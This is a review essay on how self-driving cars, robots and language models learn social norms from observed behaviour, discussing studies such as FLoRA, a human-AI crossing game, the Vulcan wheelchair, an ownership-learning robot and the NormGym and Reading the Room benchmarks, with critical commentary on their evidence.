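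In a master's thesis, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, Koev (2026) argues that a single reward function fitted to a mixture of calm and aggressive drivers may become an arbitrary average of them or favour one group. A car trained on it may avoid crashes but still ignore etiquette, such as waiting for a pedestrian. Koev lets the designer choose how considerate the car should be and steers the learned reward towards that choice. This worked in simulations, but it does not establish what local drivers expect from each other.

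### Learning explicit rules from recorded driving

*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns rules in temporal logic from nuPlan, a large dataset of human driving in Singapore, Pittsburgh, Boston and Las Vegas. Many self-driving systems propose several paths and score them to choose the best. FLoRA learns the scoring rules, which experts usually write by hand.

The researchers supply 83 basic statements about the road and the planned path, such as "the car is within the speed limit" or "the car is overtaking". Each statement gets a value between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). A network then combines the statements in layers. One layer selects whether each statement has to hold now, always or eventually. The next selects whether to negate each statement and joins the statements in pairs with "and" or "or". The last joins the pairs into one formula. During training,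 the network uses weighted mixtures of these options so that it can improve gradually. After training, the researchers keep the option with the greatest weight at each point and simplify the result into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this".

The recordings contain only good driving, so they can't be used to reject a formula such as "the car is in its lane or it isn't", which gives every recorded drive a perfect score but rules nothing out. FLoRA therefore keeps tightening the numerical limits in its rules, such as the minimum safe distance, and favours "and" over "or". Rules that become too strict fit the recorded drives less well, which limits the tightening. In the researchers' test, all the learned rules were trivial when FLoRA used neither the tightening nor the preference for "and", and none were when it used suitable amounts of both.

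FLoRA extracted 124 rules in all. It learned these three in almost every run:

| Learned rule | Possible reasons for it |
|---|---|
| Always stay within the drivable area | Law and avoiding a crash |
| If the path always keeps a safe time to collision, it must always be comfortable | Comfort |
| If the car exceeds the speed limit, it must overtake at some point | Custom or impatience |

The third rule is the most interesting, because speed limits in most places make no exception for overtaking. If the rule is accurate, FLoRA has found a way that drivers regularly depart from written law. In situations where drivers rarely overtook, such as when following another car, FLoRA sometimes learned a plain speed limit instead.

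Xiong and colleagues then used the rules to choose among 15 proposed paths in a simulator. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine safety, compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort.

| Test | Expert rules | Neural network | FLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations, others replay their recorded paths | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| All situations, others react | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Near pedestrians and cyclists, others replay their recorded paths | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
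| Near pedestrians and cyclists, others react | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

FLoRA did slightly better than the expert rules overall and much better than the neural network, while producing rules that people can read. Its advantage over the expert rules disappeared in the test most relevant to the crossing, which involved driving near pedestrians and cyclists when other road users could react. The system also received the other cars' paths for the next four seconds, which a real car wouldn't have.

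These scores measure how well the rules work for driving, not which rules drivers expect each other to follow. FLoRA doesn't infer drivers' destinations or work out what they gave up, so a rule that protects passengers from sharp braking has the same form as one that protects a pedestrian's right of way. FLoRA also can't learn a turn-taking rule unless one of the supplied statements mentions who arrived first.

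*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) also learns from real traffic, using drone recordings of German junctions, motorways and roundabouts. It estimates how plausible each small change in a car's situation would be for a human driver, then plans paths that avoid implausible changes. Geng and colleagues report that these paths never broke the soft constraints in their tests. That is a good result for a planner, but it doesn't show why human drivers avoid certain movements, which might be forbidden, dangerous or merely awkward.

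*A Framework for the Unsupervised Inference of Relations* (Morse, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that searches records of simulated traffic for statements that are never false. The method aims to find relations such as "if the car in front slows down, this car slows down" and "if there is a red light ahead, this car stops". The first could be prudence and the second is a legal obligation, but they can easily look alike because the method treats both as regularities in behaviour.

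### A crossing game with human players

Researchers have to guess what drivers in real recordings wanted. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a computer game with known rewards. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, on fixed paths that cross, and each can only speed up or slow down. Both start with 50 points and lose some for the time they spend changing speed. Whoever gets across first gains 50. If they collide, both lose their remaining points, and the car's player gets −100 and the pedestrian's −150.

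The researchers recruited 96 adults and recorded 3,456 games between them, lasting about six seconds each. Players didn't know whom they were playing, and sometimes their opponent was a computer, which made it harder to build up a relationship with a particular partner. The researchers then sorted the games between people by the two players' combined score and looked for differences between the good games and the bad ones. They identified three principles:

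- **Outcome predictability:** in good games, it soon becomes clear who will go first. The researchers trained a network to predict the outcome and measured its uncertainty by entropy. Equal chances of the pedestrian going first, the car going first and a collision give 1.58 bits, while chances of 90%, 8% and 2% give about 0.54.
- **Value alignment:** one player claims priority and the other yields. The players' SVO angles then add up to about 90°. The sum is lower when both race ahead and higher when both hold back.
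- **Advantage awareness:** the player who starts closer or faster usually goes first. The car also tends to go first from an equal start, because its player has less to lose in a collision.

These principles describe successful coordination well, but they are less clearly social norms. Yielding to someone who is obviously going first is in a player's own interest, since the penalty for a collision is far larger than the 50-point bonus. The third principle could follow from the penalties alone. Players also weren't asked what they expected of each other or thought they ought to do, so the study can't show that the principles meet Bicchieri's conditions. On her account, they seem closer to a convention for solving a coordination problem.

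The second principle may also be partly circular. Yang and colleagues calculate each angle from how far and how fast the two players have moved, so a player who is slow for any reason counts as altruistic. Saying that the angles add up to 90° is then partly saying that one player was fast and the other slow.

The researchers next tested whether the principles help five lightweight language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, play the game. The models couldn't respond fast enough for live play, so they took over from a human player for two seconds at each of 6,924 points in the recorded games. The opponent repeated their recorded actions. A separate network estimated the chances of a collision and of the model going first.

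Given only a description of the game, three models made collisions more likely than human players did, but didn't improve their own chances of going first. A fourth improved its chances but also made collisions more likely, and GPT-5.4-Mini was safer but too hesitant. When the researchers added the three principles to the prompt, the first three models became safer than the human players and went first about as often. The models applied principles that the researchers had found, so this didn't test whether the models could infer norms themselves.

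For live games, the researchers trained small, fast networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under four prompts. Another 24 adults played against all four. The table compares the two players' combined scores, with the average for human pairs set to 100. The figures come from the percentage differences that Yang and colleagues report.

| Prompt behind the network | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Description of the game only | About 37 |
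| Infer the opponent's intention first | About 95 |
| Put avoiding collisions first | About 128 |
| Follow the three principles | 143 |

The study emphasises that the principles nearly quadrupled the basic prompt's score and beat human pairs by 43%. But telling the model to put avoiding collisions first achieved most of the gain over the basic prompt, and the principles scored only 12% higher than that instruction. The human pairs were also different people from those who played against the networks. Still, participants earned more against the network based on the principles than against any of the others, so its success didn't come at their expense.

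Yang and colleagues also trained networks to imitate the human players directly. None did as well in simulated games as the network based on the principles, and the one trained only on the best human games did worse than those also trained on poorer ones. The researchers think it never learned how to recover when coordination started to fail. The same problem could affect methods such as FLoRA that learn only from good behaviour. A test of four small networks is too little evidence for the researchers' broader conclusion that networks can't learn the logic of human coordination by imitation.

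### Has anyone gone all the way from trajectories to norms?

A complete study would start with real trajectories, infer where people were going, identify when they set their goals aside, and explain this by an explicit norm that they share. No such study seems to have been published, although relevant work is spread across several fields and one may exist. Researchers have demonstrated some of the steps separately:

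| Step | Evidence from real roads |
|---|---|
| Measure what yielding changed | The Aachen study compares yielding drivers with drivers who met nobody |
| Infer what drivers value | SocialTraj estimates drivers' concern for others on motorways |
| Check that one road user's action caused another's | Howard and colleagues test this on motorway recordings |
| Learn constraints or explicit rules | DRIVE learns constraints, and FLoRA learns readable rules |
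| Show that a rule is a shared norm rather than law, prudence or taste | None of these studies does |

The third step matters because a driver who slows down near a pedestrian may be slowing down for a bend. In *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025) first infer how much a driver values speed, staying in lane and keeping a safe distance when making a decision. They then simulate what the driver would have done if the other car hadn't acted as it did. If the driver's best plan changes, they conclude that the other car's action caused the response. They tested this on 115 highway scenes in which one car was close behind another.

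This comparison could be a good way to find genuine yields, but it doesn't test for norms and may even hide them. One of the rewards is for staying at least two seconds behind the car in front, as driving authorities often recommend. The method therefore treats a driver who follows this recommendation as someone who likes keeping that distance.

Even a complete study would probably have gaps, because some important situations are rare in ordinary traffic. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) illustrates this with what appear to be simulated drivers at a crossing. They enter only if the light is green, no pedestrian is within 3 metres and no emergency vehicle is present, and they never stop on the crossing. The learner is given only examples of drivers who comply, along with one rule written by an expert. All the models tested, including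 a simple lookup of past cases, detected violations in situations similar to the training data. Their results differed in unfamiliar situations, where the written rule could help and the observations couldn't. A car that learned from real traffic might also need a written rule about ambulances, because it could record a crossing for weeks without encountering one.

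## What have robots learned in corridors, homes and other shared spaces?

There are few written rules about who should go first when two people meet in a narrow corridor, but people seem to apply some road rules in such places. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) asked 116 people in the United States and Canada about a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or airport terminal. Participants expected the cart to follow common traffic rules, even though none officially apply there. When everyone in a corridor was walking the same way, those who imagined themselves as pedestrians preferred the cart on the left, mostly because faster vehicles keep left on the road.

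Robots usually have far less data about these places than researchers have about roads, and people may act differently because a robot is there. But people can tell a robot when it has done something wrong.

### Keeping right in a corridor

*Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning* (Johnson and Kuipers, 2018) describes an early robot that learned a norm by watching pedestrians. The robot, a self-driving wheelchair called Vulcan, explored buildings at the University of Michigan and tracked people with lasers.

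Vulcan described each person's position as a number from 0 (touching the left wall) to 1 (touching the right wall), relative to the direction the person was walking. It divided this range into equal strips and counted how often people were in each. Suppose a corridor has four strips, and out of 100 sightings, 8 are in the far-left strip, 17 in the next, 40 in the next and 35 in the far-right one. The robot treats these shares as probabilities and adds a cost to positions that people seldom use, so its planner prefers the right half. It still takes account of its destination and the risk of a collision. (The published formula gives popular positions the higher cost, which looks like a slip, because the text describes the reverse.)

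People's behaviour also depends on who else is in the corridor, and a small dataset can't cover every possible arrangement of people. If each of five people can be in any of ten strips and walking in either direction, there are 3.2 million arrangements. Johnson and Kuipers divide the corridor into a few bins and record only whether each bin is empty, holds somebody going the robot's way, or holds somebody coming towards it. Two bins give nine arrangements, which a robot can learn about in a reasonable time.

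A gateway is the boundary between two areas, such as a corridor and a junction. The researchers then compared Vulcan's ordinary planner with one that included the learned norm, running each for about 90 minutes among people who didn't know about the experiment.

| | Ordinary planner | Planner with the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's average position in corridors | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Robot's average position at gateways | 0.49 | 0.61 |
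| Pedestrians' average position in corridors | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Pedestrians' average position at gateways | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Oncoming pedestrians who passed on the robot's left | 59.5% of 42 | 88.5% of 61 |
| Average passing distance | 0.50 m | 0.52 m |

The robot Vulcan learned to keep right. Pedestrians also moved 15–20 cm to the right in corridors, but the small change at gateways wasn't statistically significant. Johnson and Kuipers suggest that people found the robot easier to predict and so followed the norm more closely themselves.

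There may be a simpler explanation, though, which is that people coming towards the robot just used the extra space it left them. The robot had moved about 40–50 cm to its right, which left more room on its left, and that is the right-hand side for anyone coming towards it. Pedestrians walking in the same direction as the robot would be a better test, because its move left them less room on the right, but the published averages combine both directions. The statistical significance of the shift may also be overstated, because the robot recorded positions 20 times a second and readings of the same person aren't independent.

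Counting positions can reveal a convention like this one, even though people give up almost nothing by following it. But Vulcan treats any bias as a norm, so it would also learn to keep right if people were only avoiding a row of doors on the left. Watching people in several buildings reduces this risk. The method also describes positions relative to the walls rather than by map coordinates, so the robot can apply what it learns in a corridor it has never visited.

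### Giving way without a rule

Where a passage is too narrow for two to pass, keeping right doesn't help and one has to wait. Software such as ORCA, which adjusts each agent's speed and direction to avoid collisions, has no rule for whose turn it is. A designer can add one, such as "wait if someone is already coming through", but will probably not foresee every situation.

Through inverse reinforcement learning, a robot in a realistic simulation of a narrow crossing learned from a few demonstrations to predict a cost map, which shows how undesirable each place is given the layout and people's movements. By avoiding the more undesirable places, the robot yielded to an oncoming person and prevented deadlocks, in which each party blocks the other.

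However, the map contains no explicit norm. It may give entering the passage a high penalty when a person approaches, but that could reflect a rule about priority or just the danger of a collision. A written rule would show which without an experiment, but with the map, one could try to separate the two by letting the robot reach the passage well before the person. If the demonstrators were following a first-come rule, the penalty should then be low, whereas a rule of always deferring to people would keep it high.

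### When the observer is in the way

A robot that watches people from the middle of a pavement affects their behaviour because they have to walk round it, whereas a camera above a road hardly affects the drivers it records.

*PeRoI* (Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues, 2025) measured how pedestrians react to robots, using an overhead camera at two outdoor sites. The researchers recorded 15,461 pedestrian paths with no robot present, 2,948 with a stationary robot and 260 with a moving one. Depending on the robot, 26–34% of the pedestrians avoided it and 2–8% were attracted to it. A four-legged robot attracted the most people and an industrial platform the fewest. The researchers labelled these reactions by hand, so the percentages depend partly on what they counted as a change of course.

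Scobee and Sastry's method inferred an obstacle from the way volunteers walked round it. If a robot applied the method to these pedestrians but left itself out of its model, it might wrongly infer that people mustn't walk where it is standing. Recordings made without a robot avoid this problem, but they can't show how people expect a robot to behave.

People may also treat robots in ways they wouldn't treat each other. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, followed commercial delivery robots through two districts of Seoul for a week each. Pedestrians consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside and often asked people to let them pass. People also touched the robots freely, and some opened their food compartments. Cheon and Shin take this as a sign that there are no settled norms yet for dealing with robots. They call their findings partial, because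 their paper mainly presents a research method.

### Do people who give way think they should?

Zhou's (2025) doctoral thesis from Delft, *Perceived Appropriateness*, gives good reason to doubt that pedestrians are obliged to give way to robots, though a delivery robot that learned only from what people do might conclude that they are.

In the thesis's field study, a hidden operator drove a wheeled robot around a former navy base in Amsterdam at a slow walking pace. The operator ignored pedestrians and made an emergency stop only if somebody was within 50 cm of the front of the robot. Over more than 30 hours, observers recorded 427 conflicts, in which the robot and a person would have collided if neither had changed speed or direction. The robot made an emergency stop in only 13 of them. In the rest, the people gave way, usually quite early. People standing still were much less likely to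 give way, and 5 of the 14 conflicts with them ended in an emergency stop.

The researchers also interviewed 60 people straight after they met the robot. People had given way early in 9 of the 12 encounters where they felt strongly that the robot should change its behaviour, and in 4 of the 5 where they saw no need for it to change. Giving way early therefore revealed very little about whether people wanted the robot to change. Those who did tended to watch it for longer and leave it less space, which are fainter signs of disapproval than a rebuke. The sample is too small to show how reliable these signs are.

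Golchoubian and colleagues' survey suggests why people might move for a machine without accepting that it has priority. When participants imagined a cart stuck behind them, most said they would clear its path. Their reasons included discomfort at being followed (7 mentions) and the risk of being hit (6), but the cart's right of way was mentioned only twice. Participants who imagined riding in the cart mostly thought it should stay behind the pedestrian. An observer who saw people step aside out of discomfort or fear could wrongly infer a norm that carts have priority.

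The best evidence of a norm in the Amsterdam study may have come from the robot's operators. Three times, the robot met somebody carrying large boxes, and each time the operator realised afterwards that they had made the robot give way, against their instructions. They had done so for the sake of somebody who would find it hard to see the robot or move out of the way. Three cases can't establish a norm, but a norm learner should look for this kind of departure from a known goal.

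### What counts as yielding

Zhou studied how people want a robot to respond in a separate laboratory experiment. Twelve people with experience in design walked along narrow paths marked on the floor while an operator made a robot block them, follow them, accelerate and so on. They pressed a button whenever they found its behaviour inappropriate, which produced 139 complaints, including 59 about blocking and 48 about acceleration. A week later, they watched recordings of these moments and rated 12 possible responses from −2 (strongly inappropriate) to 2 (strongly appropriate). These are five of them:

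| Imagined response | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Move aside and stop | 1.19 |
| Move aside | 1.01 |
| Slow down and say what it will do next | 0.16 |
| Stop | 0.06 |
| Continue | −1.43 |

A robot that learned from traffic to stop for pedestrians would do the wrong thing in a narrow corridor, because it may still be blocking the way after it stops, unlike a car that stops before a crossing. These ratings come from only 12 people and concern responses they had to imagine, so they don't show how people would react to a robot that actually moved aside.

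The button presses are explicit feedback, which road recordings almost never contain. Without a button, a robot would have to recognise disapproval from how people look and move. Zhou tested this with recordings of 30 other participants. A model predicted how appropriate people found the robot's behaviour, and was correct 63% of the time when it used only the movements of the person and the robot. Adding estimates of the person's emotion and attention raised this to 68%, and using the participants' own reports of these raised it to 79%. A robot wouldn't normally have such reports, so 68% is the more realistic figure.

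People can misread the robot's response as well. The operator in the laboratory never knew when a participant had pressed the button, yet participants thought the robot had changed its behaviour after 96 of the 139 complaints. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot has adjusted may not correct it again.

### Learning whose things are whose

A spoken correction can convey much more than a button press. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a system that uses such corrections to learn what a robot may do with other people's belongings. The system writes each norm as a prohibition with a condition. For example, "forbid trash if ownedBy any" means that the robot mustn't throw away anything that somebody owns. Two other rules in the tests forbid it from picking up one particular person's objects and from collecting anything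 red. The robot treats any action as allowed unless a rule forbids it, whereas Scheutz and Little's cautious learner treats unfamiliar actions as forbidden.

In a video demonstration, a two-armed robot starts to throw away a red object, and the object's owner says, "No Baxter, that's mine!" From this one sentence, the robot learns that the object belongs to the speaker and that it mustn't throw away this object or the speaker's things in general. It then predicts which other objects are the speaker's from their position, their colour and when people last handled them, and leaves those alone too.

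The system can also infer a rule from separate examples. It first bans an action for every object, then adds conditions until the rule no longer covers objects that people have allowed. In another part of the video, people stop the robot from picking up three blocks that have owners and let it pick up one that has none. The resulting rule forbids picking up owned blocks.

Once the robot knows a rule, a correction can reveal an owner. Suppose it knows that it mustn't throw away owned objects, and thinks there is a 25% chance that a mug belongs to Alexis and, independently, a 25% chance that it belongs to Blake. The chance that at least one of them owns it is about 44%. If somebody tells the robot not to throw the mug away, Bayes' rule gives

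P(Alexis owns it | forbidden) = 1 × 0.25 / 0.44 ≈ 57%

and the same for Blake. The difficulty is that an unexpected correction might instead mean that the robot has the wrong rules. Like a detour that could point to either a different destination or a norm, it has two possible explanations. Ideally, the robot would weigh them together, but Tan and colleagues use a shortcut. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with its rules, the robot looks for new rules. Otherwise, it keeps the rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

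They tested the system in a simulation with 20 blocks and the three rules above. The table shows how accurately the learned rules predicted what the robot was allowed to do. A robot that assumed it could do anything would have scored 58%.

| Blocks with known permissions | Owners known | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 78.7% | 76.1% |

This is good performance from very few examples. But with less information, or when it was unclear who owned what, the learned rules often meant something quite different from the real ones, even when they led to similar predictions. A person can correct a learned rule by stating the right one.

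In a further test, the robot had to learn the rules while doing a job, with a correction after each mistake. When throwing blocks away, it made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that learned nothing. Learning helped less when collecting blocks, where the averages were 6.3 and 8.75. The physical robot appears only in the video, so there are no figures for how well the system works with real people.

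The video also shows the robot refusing when a second person asks it to throw away the first person's object, then obeying once the second person claims that the object is his alone. This is a weakness, because a rule about ownership gives little protection if the robot accepts anyone's claim to be the owner.

This method solves a different problem from the one at the crossing. The robot doesn't need to infer anyone's goal or notice a sacrifice, because somebody tells it when it has done something wrong. It learns only what it mustn't do itself, and Tan and colleagues leave learning from how people treat each other's things to future work. Learning from objections makes sense for a mug, but not for a crossing, because the robot would have to drive over it before anyone objected.

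### Knowing a norm and noticing that it applies

Residents of a home can also write down the rules in advance. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test for household robots, gives the robot's model a list of house rules and reverses the relevant ones in 11 episodes. A model that succeeds in both versions of an episode must be using the rules, because general knowledge of how households work would produce the wrong behaviour in one of them.

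Most households would never finish such a list, so a robot also needs to act on norms that nobody has mentioned. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 550 simulated scenes, where a robot could achieve an ordinary goal while either following or breaking an unstated norm. The norms included waiting in a queue, staying out of private rooms and asking before using somebody's belongings. Three models that plan from images, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, achieved the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%.

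The models followed the norms more often when the researchers gave a general reminder, such as to think about traffic rules, and most often when they stated the specific rule. A description of the relevant objects and people helped Gemini 3 Pro more than a list of general norms retrieved from a database. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be identifying which details of a scene matter. The models' training data presumably included many descriptions of queues and private rooms, so these scenes don't test whether the models could learn an unfamiliar norm from the people around them.

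## Can language models infer an unfamiliar norm by watching?

To test whether a language model can infer a norm by watching, researchers invent one it can't have read about, such as a rule that customers in a café may move only on even-numbered turns. A familiar norm wouldn't work because the model may have already learned it from its training text, which describes many human customs.

Real norms often benefit somebody, and an observer can use that benefit as evidence. Invented norms have the disadvantage that an arbitrary rule, such as one about even-numbered turns, doesn't provide this evidence.

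### A café with a hidden rule

*NormGym* puts a newcomer into a simulated community with one hidden norm. A language model controls the newcomer, and ordinary planning software controls everyone else. The community occupies a grid laid out as one of ten places, such as a café, library or bank. It has six to ten agents, including the newcomer, and each wears an orange, green or blue shirt that shows its social group. Each agent has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving.

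The 50 norms belong to four families:

| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access: where agents may go | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure: how or when an agent may act | 11 | Nobody may move on three turns in a row |
| Coordination: how agents queue | 16 | The queue starts one step to the right, then runs straight back from the counter |
| Allocation: who gets a shared resource | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door |

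At each step, the newcomer receives a picture of the scene and a written description of where everyone is. When an agent breaks the norm, a red X marks it for one step. Nothing physically prevents a violation, so the newcomer can't discover the norm by being blocked. Reaching a goal earns 10 points and a violation loses 20, so one violation cancels the reward for reaching both goals.

The newcomer learns for 200 steps in the café, pursuing its own goals while it watches the other agents. After each step, it can revise a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. One of the other agents always ignores the norm, so the newcomer should have violations to observe.

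The newcomer then keeps its final statement, without further revision, for three test episodes in the café and three in a place it hasn't visited. The researchers arranged every episode so that the shortest route would break the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it reaches both goals without a single violation. These are the success rates in the café:

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
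|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 48% | 67% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 45% | 21% | 48% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 0% | 38% | 15% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 85% | 92% | 85% | 91% |
| Best human performance | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% |

Four smaller models succeeded in at most 3% of episodes. In unfamiliar places, Opus 5's success rate dropped only to 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 41%, so what they had learned mostly wasn't tied to the café.

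The models' main difficulty was finding the norm. Opus 5 completed 96% of its goals, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm. The differences between families are less certain because each model had only one learning period per norm, so each family's figure depends on just 11 to 16 learning periods.

Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25. The researchers wanted to check that the tasks were solvable, so they reported only the best human performance on each norm. These figures can't show whether an average person would beat Opus 5.

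### Learning from one's own mistakes

The stronger models' statements improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned. The statements improved most after the newcomer's own violations and less after somebody else's. Watching others comply made almost no difference, whereas most human participants said they had relied at least partly on watching others.

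In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents mustn't move within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this belief from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction. It dropped the belief only when it received a red X itself.

Every violation in this community brings a sanction, so each of those 173 moves contradicted the belief. Compliant behaviour can therefore be very informative. Suppose the newcomer is choosing between "nobody may leave by the left door" and "everybody must leave by the right door". If one agent leaves by the bottom door without getting an X, the second rule must be false.

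Some of the preference for first-hand experience may come from how the test presents the evidence. The prompt described in the appendix reported the newcomer's own sanctions in words, while other agents' sanctions appeared as marks in the picture. A model that reads pictures poorly would therefore learn less from other agents' violations. An ideal learner would also revise its beliefs less after a typical compliant move than after a sanction, because most compliant moves fit many possible norms, but 173 moves should still have been enough.

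The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. On norms it hadn't trained on, its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53% to 84%, but its success rate in the full café test rose only from 0% to 14%. It still revised its beliefs very little after watching other agents.

### One norm, many rules

The models' statements are easy to read but often include extra rules. Opus 5 frequently listed four or more rules when the community had only one. Of all the rules it wrote, 43% had no basis in the real norm, and another 29% restated instructions it had been given, such as avoiding collisions. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added a required exit route and several areas to avoid.

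GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fewer rules, and 34% of them were at least partly correct. It also classified every model's rules, so its own figure may be less reliable. Opus 5 still had the higher success rate, perhaps because an unnecessary restriction does no harm unless it blocks the way to a goal.

### A habit that nobody enforces

If everybody in the café pauses after each move, a newcomer can't tell from the pauses alone whether they are required. The researchers used this problem to test whether GPT-5.6 Sol was only copying what it saw. They took eight norms on which it had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an extra habit. For some norms, they all left by the same door, and for others, they paused after every move. Ignoring the habit never led to a sanction, but the newcomer could find this out only by ignoring it.

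GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the norms. It did worse on the other two, which each forbade a particular door. When the bottom door was forbidden, the model took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door. Its knowledge of real cafés may have contributed to this mistake, because people who pause near a counter are usually waiting their turn.

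The six successes show that the model wasn't relying on imitation alone, but the test was lenient because the score doesn't penalise copying the habit. A newcomer that paused after every move could still get full marks. The researchers also tested only one model, on norms it had already mastered, none of them about queueing. Some of the drop on the other two norms could be chance, since a model that succeeds every time in one run may fail sometimes in the next.

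### A hidden rule of conversation

*Reading the Room* tests newcomers in a group discussion. Two agents work through difficult multiple-choice questions while following one of 48 norms about how to write messages, such as including a dagger symbol or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer follows the norm, the agents share their reasoning with it. Otherwise, they reply "No response." and never explain why.

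The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gets more answers right when it can read the others' reasoning. It discusses 50 questions, each over several rounds. At first it mostly watches, but the chance that it only watches in a given round falls quickly as the discussions continue.

A record of its last ten discussions wasn't enough for it to learn the norms. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet, also largely failed with only such a record. The researchers then added a component that edits the newcomer's messages before it sends them, and tried four designs:

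| Design | How it edits a message |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Makes it resemble the other agents' messages, without stating a norm |
| Infer + Edit | States the norm in a sentence or two, then applies it |
| Contrastive | Compares compliant messages with ones that the others refused to answer, states the norm, then applies it |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each agent believes the norm is, combines these estimates into one norm, then applies it |

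The Theory of Mind design is the most elaborate. After each discussion, a language model does the following:

1. It looks for differences between the other agents' messages and the newcomer's.
2. It writes down the newcomer's best guess at the norm and what is still unclear.
3. For each of the other agents, it writes down what that agent seems to believe the norm is. It also rates how clearly the agent is demonstrating the norm and how strongly it is enforcing it, as "none", "weak" or "strong".
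4. It checks the previous guess against the messages and writes a new one, giving more weight to agents who demonstrate the norm strongly.

Oldenburg and Tan's Bayesian newcomer skips the third step by assuming that everyone else knows the norms. It also calculates probabilities, whereas the Theory of Mind design relies on the language model's judgement at every step.

Direct Edit, the design in which the norm is never stated, did best, with an average of 61% of messages following the norm. The results of Infer + Edit depended heavily on the model, averaging 6% for Qwen3 8B, 12% for GPT-5 Nano and 63% for Gemma 4 31B.

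Some failures probably had little to do with inference. Newcomers followed norms that required one small insertion 61% of the time, but norms that required an exact count only 17% of the time. A model may have worked out that "true" must appear exactly twice and then miscounted. Small differences in wording also mattered. When Qwen3 8B ran Direct Edit, messages followed the norm of starting with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but the norm of starting with "zorbax" only 2% of the time.

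It is unclear whether estimating each agent's beliefs helps. In a separate test on six norms with Qwen3 8B, the Theory of Mind design followed the norm 20% of the time, compared with 2% for Infer + Edit. Its results varied so much between norms that the 20% average has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The Theory of Mind design also used five calls to the model for each update instead of one, and every version of it estimated the other agents' beliefs, so the test can't separate the effect of those estimates from that of the extra calls.

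### Copying one agent's quirks

The researchers next gave individual agents quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomer tended to copy these as well, and the designs and models that followed the real norm most often also copied the most quirks. In one case, the Theory of Mind design correctly identified the norm of including a lightning bolt, but its statement of the norm also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". It also made up purposes for them, such as using stars to mark secondary points. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind designs, which take sanctions into account, copied quirks somewhat less than the others.

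A quirk that only one agent has should be easier to rule out than the habit that everyone shared in the café. Suppose an explicit learner thinks that one agent in ten has a quirk of using stars, that such an agent puts one in 95% of its messages, and that agents follow a real norm equally often. One agent sends three messages with stars and the other sends three without. The first agent's stars multiply the odds of a norm by 10, because a norm or a quirk would explain them equally well. The second agent's messages divide the odds by about 7,200:

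0.05³ / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05³) ≈ 1/7,200

Overall, the odds that stars are compulsory fall by a factor of about 720. This drop comes from the shared-norm assumption, which the newcomers in these tests didn't use reliably.

Children also copy pointless actions, but developmental research cited in *Reading the Room* found that they copy fewer when copying has drawbacks. To test whether models also become more selective, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell for nearly every design and model, by more than half for Gemma 4 31B. The researchers conclude that the models couldn't stop copying. However, a single required symbol may also be harder to notice in a message full of verse and long lists, which would lower compliance even without extra copying.

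### Acting on a norm once it is known

A model can also work out a norm but fail to act on it. Zhao and colleagues' test of robot planners, which used familiar norms, helps to separate this problem from failure to work out the norm. The table gives the combined results for the three models with no cue, with a general reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", and with the specific rule.

| Share of all trials | No cue | General reminder | Specific rule |
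|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the norm | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Followed the norm and achieved the goal | 20.3% | 34.5% | 50.6% |
| Failed because the model missed the norm | 47.3% | 32.8% | 12.5% |
| Failed by giving up the goal or the norm for the other | 6.8% | 18.0% | 21.9% |

The remaining failures came from misreading the scene or from not turning a known norm into suitable actions. More than a third of the plans broke the rule even when it was in the prompt. As the models missed fewer norms, they more often failed to satisfy both the norm and the goal. For instance, when a lost robot had to ask for directions, telling the models not to interrupt a conversation raised compliance from 69% to 93%, but the share of plans that both complied and got directions fell from 56% to 43%.

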